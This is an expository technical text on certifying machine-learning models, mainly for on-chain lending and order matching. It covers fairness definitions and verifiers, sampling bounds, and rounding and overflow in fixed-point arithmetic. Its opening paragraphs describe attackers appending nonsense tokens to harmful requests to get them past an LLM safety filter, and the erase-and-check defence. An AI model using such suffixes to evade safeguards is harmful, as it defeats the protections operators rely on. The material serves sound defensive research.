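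An operator can also guarantee something about a language model without analysing its weights. Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues proposed a method called erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 nonsense tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The operator runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request. If the filter recognises that version as harmful, the operator blocks the text, whatever the attacker added.

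The guarantee is exact, but its strength depends on how accurately the filter classifies requests without inserted text. Each extra check is also another chance to block a harmless request. If the attacker can insert one block of text anywhere in a 100-token request, the operator needs about 2,000 checks, and the number soon becomes unmanageable if the attacker can scatter the inserted text.

Other recent work gives statistical guarantees. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines a probability distribution over conversations of several turns, samples from it, and calculates a confidence interval for how often the model gives a catastrophic answer. For the worst model tested, the lower limit was as high as 70% for some distributions, which is strong evidence of a problem.

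A low upper limit on the failure rate is less reassuring for a contract that handles money. If 1,000 sampled conversations contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for conversations drawn from the same distribution. An attacker will look for the failures that this limit still allows, or for conversations that the distribution never produces.

Distance is also a poor measure of similarity for free text. "Pay 100" and "pay 1000" differ by one character but should lead to different actions, so a specification that required the same action for both would be wrong. Two paraphrases may share hardly any words but should still get the same response. Measuring distance between a language model's internal representations helps only if those representations reliably reflect meaning, and no one has proved that they do.

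### Which on-chain models are within reach

Typical scoring models that are small enough to run inside a contract are generally also small enough to verify completely, while those that need outside computation generally are not. A ReLU network the size of those in ACAS Xu is small enough for both, and today's tools may also be able to prove properties over its whole input range. The proof has to cover the integer arithmetic the contract performs, which can be harder to verify than arithmetic on ordinary numbers.

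A model small enough to run on-chain can still be hard to verify. At 8 gas per weight, the largest of the small vision transformers would need at least 608,000 gas, about as much as 29 transfers. It would actually need several times more because a transformer uses the same weights on each part of the image, but a contract could perhaps still run the model. The best established verifier fails on more than a third of the hard questions about it. The drone controller has 275 weights and would need very little gas, but most tools could not prove any property of it.

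Some models that are too large to run on-chain can still be verified. A database component with 37 million weights would need at least 296 million gas, as much as about 14,000 transfers, so it would have to run off-chain. α,β-CROWN proved every property in the benchmark that contains it, including limits on the component's prediction error. Pessimism about verification is justified for language models, because they combine billions of weights, attention, and inputs that an attacker can rewrite freely.

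A lender that wants a complete proof should therefore prioritize limiting the number of inputs over limiting the number of weights. It should also prefer ReLU layers or small tree ensembles to attention, and run a verifier on early versions of the model to check whether the properties the lender needs can be proved.

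## Certifying fairness

The lending model has no input for sex, race or age, so two applicants who differ only in one of these always get the same decision. A lender could publish this as a valid proof of fairness, but the model could still treat groups differently. If one group of applicants pledges tokens with volatility below 0.5 and another pledges full collateral in tokens with volatility above 0.6, the model lends to everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second. Whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and some common definitions conflict.

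### Four definitions

Let $g$ be an applicant's group, 0 or 1. Let $y=1$ if the applicant would repay, and $\hat{y}=1$ if the contract lends. Statistical parity compares the two groups' approval rates. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, write these as gaps:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |P(\hat{y}=1 \mid g=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid g=1)|$$
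$$\Delta_{EO} = |P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, g=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, g=1)|$$

Equal predictive value compares how often approved borrowers repay:

$$\Delta_{PV} = |P(y=1 \mid \hat{y}=1, g=0) - P(y=1 \mid \hat{y}=1, g=1)|$$

These are all forms of group fairness, and a specification for any of them sets a limit on the gap, such as 0.05.

Individual fairness is about pairs of people. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, require that the protected attribute never changes the decision. For a network $f$ with ordinary inputs $x$, this means

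$$f(x, g_1) = f(x, g_2) \quad \text{for all } x, g_1, g_2$$

A looser version also lets an ordinary input differ slightly, for example by one working hour a week, and still demands the same decision.

### Why a lender has to choose

Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who would repay. Let PPV be the share of approved applicants who repay, and FNR the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses. The share of the group that is both approved and able to repay is $p(1-\text{FNR})$, and it is also the approval rate times PPV. So

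$$\text{approval rate} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\text{PPV}}$$

If the groups have the same PPV and FNR, their approval rates are proportional to their base rates. A lender whose groups repay at different rates therefore can't satisfy equal predictive value, equal opportunity and statistical parity at once, unless it approves nobody who would repay.

A similar calculation gives the false positive rate (FPR), the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan:

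$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. These base rates are far too low for a real lender, but they keep the numbers simple:

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
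| Would repay and get a loan | 400 | 160 |
| Would default and get a loan | 100 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

The lender could raise group 1's false positive rate to 20% by lending to 160 people in the group who would default, but then only half of the group's approved borrowers would repay. If it instead approved 500 people in group 1 to match group 0, at most 200 of them would repay. It could also tighten lending to group 0, but it would then refuse more people who would have repaid.

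Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. They showed that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. A given score must correspond to the same probability in both groups, people with a good outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with a bad outcome.

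The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were far more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true when recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups. A verifier can prove that a model meets either standard, but someone must first choose which standard to apply.

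### Turning individual fairness into a search for pairs

Suppose training had given the lending model a penalty of 0.1 for group 1, so that the score became $s(c,v) - 0.1g$. As with monotonicity, a verifier compares two copies of the model, with the same collateral and volatility but with $g=0$ in one and $g=1$ in the other. Full collateral with a volatility of 0.55 is a counterexample, because the applicant scores 0.05 in group 0 and gets the loan, but scores −0.05 in group 1 and does not.

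*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) points out that this kind of fairness is a global property, so a verifier for local robustness is not enough. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) joined two copies of each network and ran α,β-CROWN on the result. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

FairQuant bounds the two copies separately and splits the input range when the bounds are too loose. In the lending example, whenever volatility is at most 0.5, the original score is at least 0.15, so the contract lends to both groups. This proves the decision fair for half of all inputs. When collateral and volatility are both above 0.9, the contract refuses both groups, which is also fair by this definition. When collateral is above 0.9 and volatility is between 0.53 and 0.57, it lends to group 0 and refuses group 1, so that whole region is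 provably unfair. Further splitting would show that the decisions differ on 6.75% of the input square.

This percentage is a share of possible inputs, and the share of real applicants in the unfair region may be much higher or lower. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) measured both shares for a set of existing networks in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. In a network trained on COMPAS data, changing a person's age could change the decision for about 45% of the real records but 11% of randomly generated inputs. In a network trained on bank marketing data, the share was lower for real records (1.1%) than for random inputs (6.7%).

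### What verifiers have settled

Fairify, which Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan presented in 2023, divides the input range into pieces and gives each to a logical solver. Biswas and Rajan tested it on 25 networks, none with more than 300 hidden units. According to Zhang and Sun, it found 19 unfair, left 6 undecided and proved none fair.

In 2024 Anagha Athavale and colleagues also used two copies of a network, but required matching decisions only where the network is confident. Under the looser definition, if a difference of one hour of work a week must never change a decision, 20 hours must give the same result as 21, 21 the same as 22, and so on, so working hours cannot affect the decision at all. Exempting low-confidence decisions allows a boundary between approval and refusal, much as it did in the spam and website detectors of Chen and colleagues.

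FairQuant, which its authors presented at a conference in 2025, reports the share of the input range it has settled. It had a limit of 30 minutes per network and always finished in time, usually within seconds. These are six of the 32 networks:

| Data and protected attribute | Inputs | Hidden units | Proved fair by Fairify | Proved fair by FairQuant | Proved unfair by FairQuant | Undecided by FairQuant |
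|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 300 | 3.7% | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| German credit, age | 20 | 9 | 3.0% | 58.4% | 0% | 41.6% |
| German credit, age | 20 | 124 | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Adult income, gender | 13 | 128 | 0% | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |
| COMPAS, race | 6 | 24 | 80.0% | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| COMPAS, race | 6 | 10,000 | 0% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

FairQuant found at least one counterexample in each of the 32 networks, so none is fair over its whole input range. Size is again a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. FairQuant left over 40% of inputs undecided for a network with nine hidden units, but it decided every input for one with 10,000 hidden units.

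However, anyone could get the result for the largest network without a verifier, by running the network on every input. For all seven COMPAS networks, the unfair share equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625, which implies that the input range contains only 625 pairs, or 1,250 inputs. The German credit data allow more than 435 trillion inputs, so those results are better evidence of what the method can do.

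Testing tools search for unfair pairs without trying to prove that none exist. PyFair, described in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), builds a double network with shared ordinary inputs and generates new test cases from constraints in the network's calculations.

### Repairing an unfair network

ProF, Ma and colleagues' method, modifies a network so that it is provably fair around chosen records. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar values in the last hidden layer. It then uses a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest change to the final layer that gives everyone similar to a chosen record the same decision. A 0-or-1 variable for each chosen record lets the solver choose whether that decision is yes or no.

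Ma and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that outputs $1 - 0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2$, where

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 6x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 6x_2)$$

The protected attribute $x_1$ runs from 0 to 8, and $x_2$ may vary between −1 and 1. A person at $(4,0)$ scores 0.2 and a similar person at $(8,1)$ scores −0.6, so the network treats them differently. The two hidden units never add up to more than 16, so changing both weights from −0.1 to −0.0625 would be enough to repair the network. Interval arithmetic allows both units to reach 14 together, so a repair based on it has to change the weights to about −0.036. ProF uses linear bounds like those in CROWN, which limit the sum to 19.6 and allow weights of about −0.051, so its repaired network stays closer to the original than one repaired using interval arithmetic.

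In the main experiments, ProF repaired networks from four datasets, using 100 training records each time. It proved fairness for everyone similar to those records and took 18 seconds on average. Accuracy fell by about 2.3 percentage points. Over the full datasets, the measured share of people whose protected attribute could change the decision dropped from about 10% to 0.43%, but ProF did not prove this reduction. For race in the Adult income data, 1.48% of records still had an unfair counterpart after the repair, compared with 0.64% for a competing method that offers no guarantee.

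Zhang and Sun aim to prove fairness over the whole input range. They start from a network with tiny random weights, which is easy to verify because it is not yet accurate, and then train it with a method that they prove preserves fairness. To protect the sensitive attribute, the training uses randomised response, a survey technique in which a random answer sometimes replaces the true one.

The operator can also satisfy their definition much more simply by feeding the model the same fixed value of $g$ for everyone, so that the attribute can never affect a decision. This makes exact individual fairness easy to guarantee for a new model, though the model loses some accuracy if it relied on the attribute. Verification is more useful for checking somebody else's model, or for the looser definition, which also allows small differences in other inputs.

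None of this prevents indirect discrimination. Zhang, Dong and colleagues note that removing the sensitive attribute is not enough, because other features are correlated with it. They cite a study of credit-risk models that disproportionately disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. In the example at the start of this section, volatility separated the two groups perfectly, although group membership was not an input to the model.

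### Group fairness is a claim about a population

The probabilities in the group definitions depend on who applies as well as on the weights. In the lending model with the penalty of 0.1 for group 1, the approval rates would differ by 6.75 percentage points if applicants in both groups were spread evenly over the input square. If all applicants had volatility below 0.5, the contract would approve everyone and the gap would be zero. A proof of group fairness therefore needs either an assumption about the population or a sample from it.

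Suppose an auditor draws $n$ random applicants from each group and runs the model on them. Let $r$ be a group's true approval rate and $\hat{r}$ the rate in its sample. For independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality says

$$P(|\hat{r} - r| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For 99% confidence overall, the auditor can allow each group a 0.5% chance of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.005 gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 400}{2n}}$$

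With 10,000 cases per group, $t$ is about 0.0173. Both rates could be off by that much in opposite directions, so the margin on the gap is about 0.035. If the measured gap is 0.02, the true gap is at most 0.055. To certify a limit of 0.05, the auditor would need a measured gap of 0.015 or less. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the sample rates narrows the margin to 0.023. With the first method, reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 120,000 cases per group.

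The audit cases must be fresh, meaning nobody used them to train or choose the model. If a developer tests 100 models on the same sample and publishes the one with the smallest gap, the margin rises to about 0.046. If the developer can train on the audit cases, the bound no longer applies.

Measuring equal opportunity takes more data because it counts only people who would repay. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, samples of 10,000 contain about 5,000 and 2,000 such people, and the margin grows to about 0.063. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so to measure equal opportunity properly, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants whom the model rejects and accept the losses. Equal predictive value is easier to measure because it concerns only people who received loans.

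### When the population changes

The sampling bound applies to the population on the day of the sample. If newcomers replace 5% of the applicants in each group, each approval rate can move by up to 0.05 and the gap by up to 0.10. In the example with a measured gap of 0.02, the limit on the true gap would rise from 0.055 to 0.155.

On-chain lending can see much faster changes. Suppose both groups pledge full collateral in tokens with volatility of 0.45, so the contract lends to everyone. Overnight, the volatility of the token that group 1 prefers rises to 0.65, and the next day the contract refuses everyone in group 1. The contract's code and weights haven't changed, and the old certificate is still true of the old applicants.

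Some training methods allow for such changes. Ma and colleagues mention Shifty, a 2022 method that gives high-confidence fairness guarantees under demographic shift, when the make-up of the population changes after training. Any such guarantee has to assume a limit on the change, and nobody can set a reliable limit for a token that might collapse. The lender can take new samples regularly, but it will notice a sudden shift only after the contract has made some unfair decisions.

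If a proof shows that changing only the protected attribute never changes the model's decision anywhere in the input range, that guarantee holds regardless of who applies.

### Wallets instead of people

A wallet address does not show its owner's sex, race or age. A contract that has only addresses cannot calculate any of the group gaps, so an auditor has to find out who the owners are. The auditor can ask for volunteers, but people who agree to link their identity to their wallet may differ from those who refuse. If 60% of each group respond, the approval rate of the other 40% is unknown, and a group's true rate could differ from the measured one by as much as 0.4, however many people are surveyed.

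One person can also hold many wallets. Suppose group 0 has 100 people. The lender refuses 90 of them, who have one wallet each, and approves the other 10, who have nine each. It has approved half of the group's 180 wallets but only 10% of its people. If group 1 has 100 people with one wallet each and the lender approves 50, the gap is zero when measured by wallets but 0.4 when measured by people. Anyone who wants to improve the figures can open more wallets.

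The sampling bound is also weaker when people hold multiple wallets, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent cases. If 10,000 wallets belong to 1,000 people with ten each, and all of a person's wallets get the same decision, the auditor has only 1,000 independent cases. The margin is then about 0.11 instead of 0.035.

Some wallet features can stand in for the missing attributes. If people in one country began using a blockchain later than people elsewhere, account age partly reveals nationality. A wallet's active hours may reveal its owner's time zone. Suppose a contract lends only to accounts more than a year old, and 80% of group 0's accounts qualify but only 40% of group 1's. The approval gap is 0.4, although the contract has no information about groups.

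A verifier can treat account age as if it were a protected attribute and prove that it never changes the decision. This would make the lender's model less secure, because account age is hard to fake (though old accounts may be for sale), while a payment history is not. The reasoning that Chen and colleagues applied to Twitter followers would therefore support keeping account age in the model, even though removing it may make the model fairer between groups.

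Testing the features one at a time can also miss proxies. Account age, active hours and choice of token might each be only weakly related to nationality but together predict it well. The verifier would have to vary all of them at once to rule out their combined influence, and a model that ignored them all might have little useful information left.

### Fairness between kinds of order

Research on trading uses the same terms with a different meaning. In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a network to match buy and sell orders on an exchange. Their groups are kinds of order or trader, defined by connection speed, order size or type of participant. They want slower or smaller traders to get their orders filled about as well as others. This could matter a great deal to traders, but it would not establish fairness by race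 or sex. Some of the authors work for companies in this field, and the paper is marked as work in progress.

The constraint limits an expected total cost over time:

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ measures unfairness at step $t$, $d$ is the limit, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later steps count for less. The limit applies to an average over possible runs of the market, so individual trades and even whole days can be unfair without violating it.

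The printed formula for the cost has a further problem. For statistical parity it is

$$c_t = \left(\frac{I(g_t=1)\,m_t}{\mu_1} - \frac{I(g_t=0)\,m_t}{\mu_0}\right)^2$$

where $m_t$ is the share of the incoming order that the network expects to fill, $\mu_g$ is how often orders from group $g$ arrive, and $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each order belongs to one group, so one of the two terms is always zero and the formula never compares the groups. If both groups place half of the orders and the exchange fills them all, the cost is 4 at every step. If it fills only group 1's orders, the average cost drops to 2. The formula therefore rewards shutting a group out. The experiments report low gaps between groups, so the software may calculate the cost differently.

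The main theorem is about a training process in which a controller compares the measured unfairness with the limit after each round and adjusts a safety margin for the next. Cheng and colleagues argue that this feedback loop stays stable if the errors in each round are bounded, and that it removes any constant error in the long run. The theorem does not guarantee that a given trade or batch of trades will be fair.

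Its proof also contains a slip, dropping a term when it rearranges the controller's equation. The resulting equation is stable only if $2\alpha_P + \alpha_I < 2$, but the paper gives the limit as 4. The constants $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_I$ set how strongly the controller reacts to the latest error and to accumulated errors, respectively. The experiments used 0.5 and 0.1, which satisfy both conditions.

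A separate guarantee covers individual fairness, meaning that similar market states should lead to similar matches. Like the Lipschitz bounds used for robustness, it limits how fast the network's output can change. But with 50 candidate orders and the paper's setting of 5, the proved limit still allows completely different matches for two states only 0.06 apart.

In tests, the trained network broke its fairness limits 2.5% of the time on NASDAQ data, 3.2% on cryptocurrency data and 6.8% under simulated news shocks. The best-known earlier method of this type broke them 12.4% of the time on NASDAQ data, and a network trained without constraints broke them at every step. The constrained network processed 8,150 orders per second, compared with 8,500 for the unconstrained one. The lower violation rates are good evidence that the training helps, but the network still sometimes broke its limits,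 so the results don't support calling it "provably fair".

The on-chain check covers less than the training does. For each batch, the exchange submits fingerprints of the market data, the model and the matches, along with its own fairness figures and the token balances. The contract confirms that the tokens paid in equal those paid out plus fees, and that the submitted fairness figures are within the limits. It does not calculate those figures, but anyone can recalculate them from the published data and dispute a false one during a challenge period, as in dispute-based checks of inference. To show that the declared model produced the matches, challengers or a committee must also run the model again.

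With three constraints, the check uses about 315,000 gas, as much as 15 transfers. The contract accepts the batch within a 12-second block, but this acceptance is provisional until the challenge period ends. Groups based on order size are also easy to manipulate. A large trader can split one order into many small ones, send them from different wallets, and receive the treatment meant for small traders, while every figure the contract checks stays within its limit.

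## Making the certificate hold for the version that runs

The proofs about the lending model treated collateral, volatility and the score as real numbers with unlimited precision, as most verifiers do. Computers round, so the network that runs is a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed, and a certificate for the analysed function may be false for the one that runs.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, point out that verifying a network properly requires first specifying the arithmetic it runs in. Real arithmetic never rounds. Floating-point arithmetic, which most servers use, keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Fixed-point arithmetic, which contracts use, stores integers that stand for fractions at a fixed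 scale $S$, so the gap is always $1/S$. Henzinger and two co-authors had earlier built a network that satisfied or violated its specification depending on how many bits it ran with, and they saw the same effect in real-world networks.

### Floating point and the order of addition

A double-precision number holds 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every integer up to $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion, but just above that it can represent only even ones. The sum $2^{53}+1$ falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to $2^{53}$. So

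$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

In real arithmetic both expressions equal 1. Few networks handle numbers this large, but shorter formats lose digits at much smaller values. In the 16-bit format float16, $2048 + 1 - 2048$ also gives 0.

A server may add up a unit's inputs in any order, and the order can change with the processor, the software library or the number of requests in a batch. Szász and colleagues tested whether the guarantees of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, hold under such differences. Each verifier approved at least one network that could behave differently once deployed. The team designed these networks to expose the problem, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks fail, but it means a real-number certificate is weak protection if the supplier of the weights may be dishonest.

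For honestly trained models, the danger of false certificates looks small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a program by Tobler and colleagues. The program's code is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, but it assumes that the network does too. On three ordinary image classifiers, at the usual radii, Murray found no certified test image with a nearby image that the 32-bit network classified differently. False certificates appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less.

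Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The handwritten-digit classifier kept almost all its accuracy, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but a search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of the total issued.

### Integer arithmetic on the chain

Validators have to agree on every balance, so Ethereum contracts have no floating-point numbers at all. At $S = 100$, a contract stores collateral of 0.6 as 60 and volatility of 0.4 as 40. The lending model then computes

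$$\mathrm{ReLU}(60-40) - \mathrm{ReLU}(60+40-100) + 15 = 35$$

which stands for a score of 0.35. Every validator gets exactly 35. Integers also add up to the same total in any order, provided nothing overflows. A verifier therefore has one exact function to analyse, whatever machines the validators own. Szász and colleagues, who see fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative, proved that interval bounds do hold for a deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations and its rounding rules. Both are easy to find out for a contract, because its code is public.

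A contract also has only finitely many possible inputs. The square of radius 0.1 around this borrower contains $21 \times 21 = 441$ pairs at $S=100$, and a short program can run the model on all of them. The lowest score is 15, so the contract lends in every case. This is a complete proof about the function that runs. At $S=1{,}000{,}000$, however, the same square contains about 40 billion pairs, and each additional input variable multiplies that number by about 200,000.

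### Verifying every bit

When there are too many inputs to try, a verifier has to reason about the rounding. In the networks that Henzinger and colleagues study, each unit computes a weighted sum of integers, divides it by a power of two, rounds down, and limits the result to between zero and a maximum. The graph of this function is a staircase, while the graph of an ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces. Methods that rely on straight lines, such as exact integer-programming solvers, lose most of their speed because every step can become a separate case. Bit-exact tools instead describe each binary digit with logical formulas and pass the formulas to a general solver.

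Henzinger and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all the NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe it also includes harder ones.

The proof encodes statements such as "for every $x$ there is a $y$ that differs from $x$", where both are 0 or 1. It gives each variable a binary number with one digit for each possible value of $x$. The number for $x$ is fixed at 01. The network's input supplies the number for $y$, and the specification compares the two numbers digit by digit. The input 10 differs from 01 in both places, so the statement is true. With $k$ "for every" variables, the numbers need $2^k$ digits, and one input can hold an answer for every combination of those variables' values.

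The theorem assumes specifications that can express more than the usual limits on scores because they can apply logic to individual digits. It also requires extremely long numbers, whereas Ethereum's integers have at most 256 bits. A counterexample for a contract is therefore a short list of integers that anyone can check by running the model once. For an ordinary limit on the score, this means that finding a counterexample is in NP, the same class as for ReLU networks in real arithmetic.

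Bit-exact verification was still slow in practice. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit image classifier with 52,650 weights. The faster of two earlier set-ups took a median of 2,798 seconds per solved handwritten digit, and their improvements cut this to 5 seconds. Most of the gain came from first computing interval bounds, then deleting the cases those bounds ruled out. Even so, they settled every question at the smallest attack radius but only 55.7% at four times that radius. These results date from 2020, and solvers have probably improved since.

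### The rounding margin

It is often easier to keep the real-number certificate and show that rounding cannot use up its margin. CROWN proved that the score is at least 0.05 everywhere in the borrower's square. Suppose that each of the model's three neurons, the two hidden units and the output, may be off by up to $1/S$. The hidden units enter the score with weights of 1 and −1, so their errors pass through at full size, and the output neuron adds its own. The score may therefore be off by

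$$\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{S} = \frac{3}{S}$$

The certificate survives if this is smaller than the margin:

| Scale $S$ | Largest error in the score | Margin of 0.05 (CROWN) | Margin of 0.15 (CROWN with one split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | lost | survives |
| 50 | 0.06 | lost | survives |
| 100 | 0.03 | survives | survives |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | survives | survives |

A tighter verifier therefore allows coarser arithmetic. The contract can still make the right decision even when the margin is lost. At $S=50$, the lending model needs to round only the constant 0.15, which scales to 7.5 and rounds to, say, 7. The lowest score in the square is then 0.14, and the contract still lends to everyone there. The allowance of $3/S$ is too pessimistic for this model because all its other weights are 1 or −1, but most networks have fractional weights and must round at every unit.

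Errors can grow quickly in deeper networks. Let $e_\ell$ be the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, and let $A_\ell$ be the largest sum of absolute weights going into any unit in that layer. Then

$$e_\ell = A_\ell\, e_{\ell-1} + \frac{1}{S}$$

With exact inputs, ten layers and $A_\ell = 3$ throughout, the final error can reach $29{,}524/S$. A margin of 0.05 is large enough at a scale of one million, where the error is at most about 0.03, but not at 100,000, where it can reach about 0.3. An Ethereum multiplication uses the same amount of gas for small and large integers, so a developer can usually fix this by choosing a larger scale.

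The formula also assumes that the verifier analysed the weights the contract stores. If it analysed the original weights, rounding them adds further error. The simplest remedy is to round the weights first and certify the rounded network.

### Overflow and division

A larger scale leaves less room before the integers overflow. Multiplying two $k$-bit numbers gives up to $2k$ bits, and Henzinger and colleagues calculate that a sum of $n$ such products needs

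$$2k + \log_2 n + 1$$

bits to be safe. With 64-bit numbers and 300 inputs to a unit, this comes to 138 bits once rounded up. That fits easily into Ethereum's 256-bit integers, but a developer who uses 128-bit integers to save storage could get an overflow. Recent versions of Solidity, Ethereum's main contract language, normally cancel a transaction when this happens. If the developer has switched off the check to save gas, the number wraps round, and a very high score can become a very low one. The real-number certificate covers neither outcome, so the proof has to include a bound on every intermediate sum.

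Division can change a decision even when the numbers are small. Suppose that just before the last division by $S=100$, a borrower's total is −50, which stands for a score of −0.005. Solidity rounds towards zero and gets 0, so the contract lends. Python's integer division rounds down and gets −1, so a Python copy of the model refuses the loan. A developer who tests only the Python copy would miss the mistake.

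The order of addition and division also matters. A unit that adds seven products of 60 and then divides by 100 gets 4, but if it divides each product first, each one rounds down to 0 and so the total is 0. At this scale the difference is 0.04, which is most of CROWN's margin.

### Proving that two versions agree

A solver can search for such differences. Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, built models to detect an attack on a financial contract before the contract carries out the transaction. They wrote the on-chain and off-chain versions of each model as formulas over integers of, for example, 256 bits. They then used Z3, a common solver for logical formulas, to search for an input on which the two outputs differ. Z3 showed that none exists for their linear, convolutional and recurrent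 models, which proves that the two versions give the same output for every input.

The models are very small. All take seven inputs, such as the time, the sender's address and the function that the transaction calls. The recurrent networks have 8 units. The largest convolutional networks have 16 filters, or about 145 weights if they have the single convolutional layer that the paper's gas formula describes. Running one of these convolutional networks once uses up to 969,788 gas, as much as 46 transfers. That is about 6,700 gas per weight, far above the minimum of 8, partly because the contract also has to fetch each weight from storage. The paper presents its gas formula as an upper bound, but the formula gives only about 42,000 gas for this network.

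The off-chain model in the proof also uses fixed-point numbers at the same scale, so the proof doesn't connect the contract to the trained floating-point model. Alhaidari and colleagues checked that connection by experiment and found no loss of precision in the weights at scales of $10^{12}$ or more. They also describe packing the weights into 32-bit integers, which have a maximum value of about 2.1 billion. At a scale of $10^{12}$, these integers can't hold a weight above about 0.002, so the contract must store the weights differently.

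The printed formula for a layer divides once, after summing the products, while the sample code divides each product separately. With seven inputs and a scale of $10^{12}$ the difference is negligible, but the two are not equal bit for bit, so a proof about one would not cover the other. Validators run the bytecode that a compiler produces from the Solidity code, and a proof about formulas would not rule out mistakes in the compiler or in the translation into formulas.

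Even a perfect proof of equality leaves the model's behaviour open. These three detectors come from the same experiments:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Normal transactions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 18.6% |
| Convolutional, 4 filters of width 4 | 92.7% | 10.4% |
| Convolutional, 4 filters of width 5 | 12.5% | 0.3% |

The first detector would block almost a fifth of honest users. The second catches 92.7% of attacks according to the paper's results table, but over 97% according to its introduction. The third misses seven attacks out of eight, and the contract reproduces those misses exactly.

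The detectors also rely on inputs that an attacker can change at almost no cost, such as the sending address and the gas limit. Chen and colleagues called such inputs low-cost features in their work on spam and website detectors. A useful specification would require that changing them never turns a flagged transaction into an accepted one. Proving that two versions of a network are equal does not establish this property, but networks this small are good candidates for a separate proof of it.

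In this system, participants also keep retraining the model. A contract accepts an update if it improves at least one of four measures, such as accuracy, on a public test set and worsens none of the others. A second contract then checks that the weights it receives match a published hash. Any earlier certificate of robustness or fairness applies only to the old weights. If each certificate included the hash of the exact integer weights it covers, the contract could reject any update without a new certificate.

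### Reducing trust in the verifier

All of this still relies on the verifier being correct, and several tools in the 2025 and 2026 competitions gave wrong answers. One remedy is to prove the verifier's code correct, which is practical for Lipschitz certification because the check for each input is short. The program checks that the winning score exceeds every other score by more than $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two scores and $\varepsilon$ is the radius.

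Tobler and colleagues took this approach in 2025. Their program computes $L$ with exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors inside the program but is slow. According to Murray, the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network alone takes tens of hours. Murray cut the time for the whole network to 19.5 seconds by doing the slowest step in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, and proved a limit on the rounding error in that step.

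Murray's method also covers rounding in the network. A floating-point network has no Lipschitz bound, because rounding can make its output jump however close two inputs are. The method therefore keeps the bound for the real-number network and subtracts two allowances for rounding:

$$\hat{m} - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is the rounded network's lead at the original input. The first allowance covers the difference between $\hat{m}$ and the true lead, and the second covers rounding error at whichever nearby input the attacker chooses.

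The same reasoning works for the lending model in fixed-point arithmetic. The borrower's score is 0.35, and a change of 0.1 in each input moves the real-number score by at most 0.2. At $S=50$, each allowance is 0.06, which leaves

$$0.35 - 0.2 - (0.06 + 0.06) = 0.03$$

The decision is certified, although CROWN's margin was too small at this scale.

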